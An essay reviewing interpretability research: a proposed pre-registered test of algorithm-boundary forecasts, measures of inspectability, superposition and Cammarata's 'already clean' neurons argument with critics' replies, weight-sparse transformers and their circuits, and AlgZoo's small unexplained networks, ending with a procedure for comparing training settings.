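The Markov-chain task is the best one for testing a boundary rule because its four algorithms have reliable labels. Researchers would first train two-layer transformers of widths 32, 64, 128 and 256, with 16 seeds per width. For each seed, they would find the number of chains at which the network begins to form an induction head before memorising. They would retune the learning rate at each width on separate seeds, using only the training loss.

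Researchers would then publish a forecast for width 1,024 before training any network of that size. If the threshold is 94 chains at width 64, as Gibson and colleagues found, and grows with the square of the width, it would be about 1,500 at width 256 and 24,000 at width 1,024. If width stops mattering beyond 256, the threshold at width 1,024 would still be about 1,500.

To decide between the two forecasts, the researchers would train 64 networks of width 1,024 on 6,000 chains, which is four times the lower forecast and a quarter of the higher one. If the square rule holds, the networks should memorise without first forming an induction head, whereas they should form one early if the threshold has stopped changing. A forecast would pass if at least 58 of the 64 networks used the algorithm it predicted, and a more even split would count against both rules. If the small networks suggested a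 different exponent, the researchers would recalculate the forecasts and the test setting before publishing them.

Another 16 networks of width 1,024 would train on an unlimited supply of chains, to measure how long an induction head takes to form at that width. That measurement would set the time limit for the main runs. Without it, a network that was slow to learn could be mistaken for one that had memorised. Whoever labels the networks should not know the forecast, and the labels should be checked with patching experiments on a few networks. Each large network would have about 23 million weights, so the test would need little compute by the standards of language models.

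Passing the test would be evidence that a boundary rule holds and that predictions can be made in advance, but only for this task. To extend the test to language models, researchers could mix the chains into ordinary text, fit the rule on models with 70 to 410 million parameters, and publish a forecast for a 1.4-billion-parameter model. The forecast would have to hold even though the model could reuse circuits it learned from the text.

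## Choosing training settings for easier inspection

Training settings might make a network easier to inspect, even if maps of small networks can't predict what a large model will learn. Some settings affect which algorithm a network learns. Li and colleagues, for example, steered language models towards one of two state-tracking algorithms by changing what the models trained on first. Researchers need a measure of inspectability to find out whether such a change makes the resulting model easier to inspect.

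### Measuring inspectability

One measure is the size of the circuit behind a behaviour. Researchers remove as much of the network as they can while keeping its loss on that behaviour below a fixed limit, then count the remaining connections. The limit has to be the same for every network, because a higher limit allows a smaller circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to 20 small tasks and takes the geometric mean of the counts.

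Another measure is the share of neurons with one describable job. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates a similar share from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls them poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

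A third measure is how well an explanation predicts the results of interventions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers then switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with a simulation based only on the description. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. This measure is the most demanding of the three because a description can sound right and still fail it.

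All three scores can improve even if we understand the network no better. Cammarata's 90% depends on what counts as one job, so broader labels raise it. A geometric mean can stay low even when nobody can follow one of the behaviours. If 19 circuits have 10 connections each and the twentieth has 10,000, the geometric mean is only 14. The prediction test can also be too easy. A judge model given Tigges and colleagues' descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, where even a vague description helps. One of their neurons responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description that omitted tornadoes would lose little accuracy, although an inspector might need to know about that response.

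The share of neurons a model needs for each token can fall while the number it needs rises. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, which raised loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary dense models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

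### Superposition and the 2022 diagram

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed similarly hard to interpret. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons (1.7%).

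The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in small networks that squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers $h$ and then try to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

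Here $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Sparsity is the probability that a feature is zero.

Their simplest phase diagram covers two features that share a single hidden dimension. One axis is sparsity and the other is the second feature's importance relative to the first. The network can do three things:

| Region | Idealised weights | Where it occurs |
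|---|---|---|
| Second feature ignored | (1, 0) | Features common, second less important |
| Second feature gets the dimension | (0, 1) | Features common, second more important |
| Superposition | (1, −1) | Features rare |

In superposition, the two features point in opposite directions. If only the first is active, with value 0.6, then $h = 0.6$ and the ReLU outputs 0.6 and 0, which is correct. If the second is also active, with value 0.5, they nearly cancel and the network outputs 0.1 and 0 instead of 0.6 and 0.5. Superposition works as long as the features are rarely active together.

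We can estimate the boundary by comparing expected losses. Let $p$ be the probability that a feature is active, and let the importances be 1 and $I$, with $I \le 1$. Superposition costs $p^2(1+I)/6$. Ignoring the second feature and always guessing its average costs $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Superposition is better when

$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I}$$

If the two features are equally important, this means each must be active less than 57% of the time. If the second is a tenth as important as the first, the limit is 16%. The true boundary differs slightly because training can adjust the weights away from these idealised values.

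The axes of this diagram describe the data, so developers have little to adjust. A language model that has to handle a huge number of rare features will overlap them unless it has far more neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping features.

### The case that networks are already clean

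Cammarata, who helped establish the older view, now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. In this new explanation, flaws in the architecture overloaded the later layers, and weak tools made them look even less coherent than they were. The early studies found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. With an improved architecture and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

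Researchers had introduced the changes responsible over the years to help deep layers learn, without interpretability in mind. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the technology site Leiphone (高, 2026), gives ConvNeXt as an example of a modern architecture with such a readable last layer. ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in many ways. For example, its layers add to a running signal, as a transformer's do, instead of replacing it. To use the result, a developer would need to introduce the changes one at a time and measure how much each contributes.

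To find out what an image neuron responds to, researchers generate a picture that activates it strongly. 高 explains that the older method took shortcuts. InceptionV1 had trained on many pictures of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appeared in the generated pictures regardless of what the neuron responded to. Cammarata's team changed the method to keep generated pictures closer to the way real images activate the network, and also looked at what suppressed each neuron. They found that the cat-and-car neuron responded to V shapes, including foxes' faces and jets of water, and was suppressed by round shapes.

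The new tools and the architecture both seem to matter. The tools made the original InceptionV1 much more readable, but Cammarata reports that retraining its original architecture still produces messy deep layers. Since the tools were the same in both cases, this mess is evidence that the architecture makes a difference.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity as recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to a wider range of inputs step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron was responding to two unrelated things.

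Superposition also predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated features. Cammarata trained versions of the improved image model over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones used broader categories instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. In a more extreme test that 高 describes, the team cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were interpretable, and a single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

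These results are evidence against superposition in the image models, but the second test is less decisive than it looks. Curves are common in images, and the 2022 diagram predicts superposition only for rare features. When features are common, it predicts that a network without enough room will drop the less important ones, so finding ten readable neurons doesn't clearly contradict it. A layer that has to store thousands of rare facts would be a better test.

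### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested language models more directly in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme published in November. They looked at both what makes each neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

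One of their examples shows why it is hard to say what counts as one job. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs but only one if judged by its output. "John" doesn't appear in an existing automated description of its inputs. The 1% figure includes only concepts contributed at the same time, so it is also compatible with a neuron that contributes different concepts on different occasions.

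*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. These results are more useful evidence than a count of readable neurons because they show that interpreting the neurons helps with a task.

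### What the critics dispute

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects early reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' internal computation that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but saw no reason to change the overall picture of the field much. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda also thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

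Potts's objection is somewhat weaker now that the November studies have supplied measurements. Hilton's objection is as strong as before, because a network can consist of readable neurons and still compute something nobody can follow. Cammarata accepts that it's unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

The connections between neurons are a particular worry because a transformer's neurons communicate through its running vector, which has fewer dimensions than the network has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the running vector but not in the MLP neurons, partly because the running vector needs much more compression and partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata could be right about neurons even though the signals passing between them overlap.

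inneratom-ai object that Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model and left out its shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. Counting the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept under the original rule from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% with a more efficient way of choosing them. They also found that in two other models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, the component that decides which tokens reach which expert. They haven't run that check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

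*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different objection. It argues that an explanation shows its value in novel situations, so how good it looks depends largely on the texts used to test it. The post suggests testing on gibberish, patterns the model must learn from context, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. As a simple baseline, it proposes checking whether the explanation tells you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

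### Training with most weights set to zero

Cammarata's account suggests that ordinary improvements in architecture make networks easier to read. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead train for readability directly. They force most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections and the model cannot easily spread a concept over many neurons.

They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, most of them with eight layers and a width of 2,048. The method has four steps:

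1. Update the weights with AdamW as usual.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Start with every entry allowed and lower $k$ steadily over the first half of training, then hold it at its final value.
4. After training, prune the network separately for each task, to find the smallest circuit that still performs it.

If a matrix has $N$ entries and training lasts $T$ steps, the limit at step $t$ is

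$$k(t) = N - (N - k_{\text{final}})\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{2t}{T}\right)$$

In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a matrix with 4.2 million entries keeps about 4,200. The optimiser still computes gradients for all weights, so a zero weight can become nonzero again if its updates make it large enough. Gao and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ as the limit tightened, and found that tightening the limit gradually brought no benefit without this adjustment. They also limited the network's internal signals less strictly, allowing about one in four to be active.

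For pruning, they give each node (a neuron, or a single channel in an attention head or the running vector) a switch $m_i$ that is either 1 or 0. A node that is switched off outputs its average value, $\bar{x}_i$, whatever the input:

$$x_i \mapsto m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad \min_m\; L_{\text{task}}(m) + c\sum_i m_i$$

The constant $c$ sets the penalty for keeping a node. A switch has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation to train the switches. It adjusts the number of nodes until the task loss reaches a target, usually 0.15, and counts the remaining connections.

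### What weight-sparse training achieves

At comparable pretraining loss, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model. The circuits were also necessary for the tasks, since switching off only the nodes in a circuit, a tiny fraction of the network, severely damaged performance.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

 

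A second circuit shows how an explanation can predict failures. The task is to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the whole context, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. But the average falls as the context gets longer. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, while two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than one among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment.

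The long-list trick also worked on dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they average too. If so, sparse training made an ordinary algorithm easier to find rather than replacing it with a different one. But shared errors are only indirect evidence of a shared algorithm, and patching the dense models would be a better test.

With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero ones gives smaller circuits but a higher loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduces both circuit size and loss, because the connections can go in more places. Longer training lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

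The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Current hardware handles scattered nonzero weights inefficiently, and many neurons stop responding to any input during training. Gao and colleagues haven't been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

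They suggest instead using sparse models to study dense ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the two models' internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. If bridges work more widely, developers could keep the capable dense model and train sparse ones only where they need an explanation.

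The evidence also comes from simple behaviours. All 20 tasks are choices between two continuations of Python code, and Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. Finding the bracket circuit also depended on knowing the task. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, which would probably be difficult to trace without examples of the task. For more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

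Some of the difficulty of inspecting a model may come from the data, and no training setting can remove that part. A model that has learned a million unrelated facts has to store them somewhere, even if each neuron is easy to interpret. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. In those cases, making the network sparse can remove unnecessary tangling, but the explanation will still be as long as the task requires.

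### Small networks that nobody fully understands

Even tiny networks can be hard to understand, which suggests that size is not the main obstacle. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that the Alignment Research Center believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers have not fully understood the next one they spent substantial effort on, which has 432.

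That network finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten. For the list 3, 9, 7, 1, the answer would be position 3. It is a recurrent network with 16 neurons. Its state $h_t$ after reading the number $x_t$, and its final logits, are

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_{t-1} + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh}h_{10}$$

The three matrices have 256, 16 and 160 entries, which add up to 432. Anyone can print them on a single page.

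Hilton's standard for an explanation is stricter than the measures above. An explanation must lead to an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from its structure, rather than just running it on examples. The estimate can be judged by comparing its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat because testing $n$ random lists gives an expected squared error of $q(1-q)/n$, where $q$ is the true accuracy, so 10,000 lists are enough to measure an accuracy of 95% to within about 0.2 percentage points. Hilton would regard matching this for the 432-parameter network as a major research breakthrough.

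The other way, which is harder still, is called surprise accounting. It measures in bits how surprising the network's accuracy remains given the explanation, and adds the surprise of any results that the explanation relies on. The explanation is complete if the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

Few inspectors need to understand a network this completely. Someone checking whether a model closes quotation marks correctly can learn a lot from a circuit of nine connections without deriving the model's exact accuracy. But AlgZoo shows that a network with few parameters can still be hard to inspect, and a small circuit may be too. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability, so they also examined some circuits by hand.

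### A procedure for choosing settings

Before training anything, a developer should decide what to measure and how: which behaviours to explain, what loss each circuit must reach, which unit to count, and what rule determines whether two responses belong to the same job. The unit needs particular care when architectures differ, as with the shared heads in grouped-query attention. It also helps to report the largest circuit alongside the average, and neuron counts alongside percentages.

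The networks compared should then have the same pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues' circuits grew with longer training, so a network whose training stopped early could look easier to inspect just because it had learned less. The developer can save copies of each network during training and compare the ones that reach the chosen loss. If a setting never reaches it, the developer should report that rather than relax the target for that setting alone.

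At first, the sweep should change one setting at a time, and the developer should train networks with several seeds at each setting. Good candidates are the share of nonzero weights, the width, weight decay and the optimiser. Weight decay and the optimiser can change what a network learns even when the training loss stays the same. The developer should also label the algorithm in each network where possible, because a circuit can shrink either when the network switches to a simpler algorithm or when it carries out the same one with fewer connections. Only a switch of algorithm would appear as a boundary on an algorithm map.

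The next step is to check behaviours that played no part in choosing the settings. For example, the developer could use 20 tasks for the sweep and hold back another 10. For each of those 10, one person writes down what the circuit implies about unusual inputs, as Gao and colleagues did for long lists, and predicts the effects of a few interventions before running them. Another person predicts the same results from the prompts alone. If the first person's predictions aren't better, the smaller circuits haven't made the network easier to understand. The inputs should include some that differ from the training text, such as the categories that testingthewaters lists.

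Finally, the developer should report the drawbacks of the chosen setting alongside its benefit. These include the extra computing for training and use, any ability lost on tasks outside the sweep, and the hours that people or AI agents spent on each explanation. If a dense model takes 10 hours to train on one graphics processor, a sparse model of comparable ability would take 1,000 to 10,000 hours, according to Gao and colleagues' figures. That could be acceptable for a small model that researchers will study for years, but for most products it would be worth first trying a change of architecture or optimiser that needs less computing.
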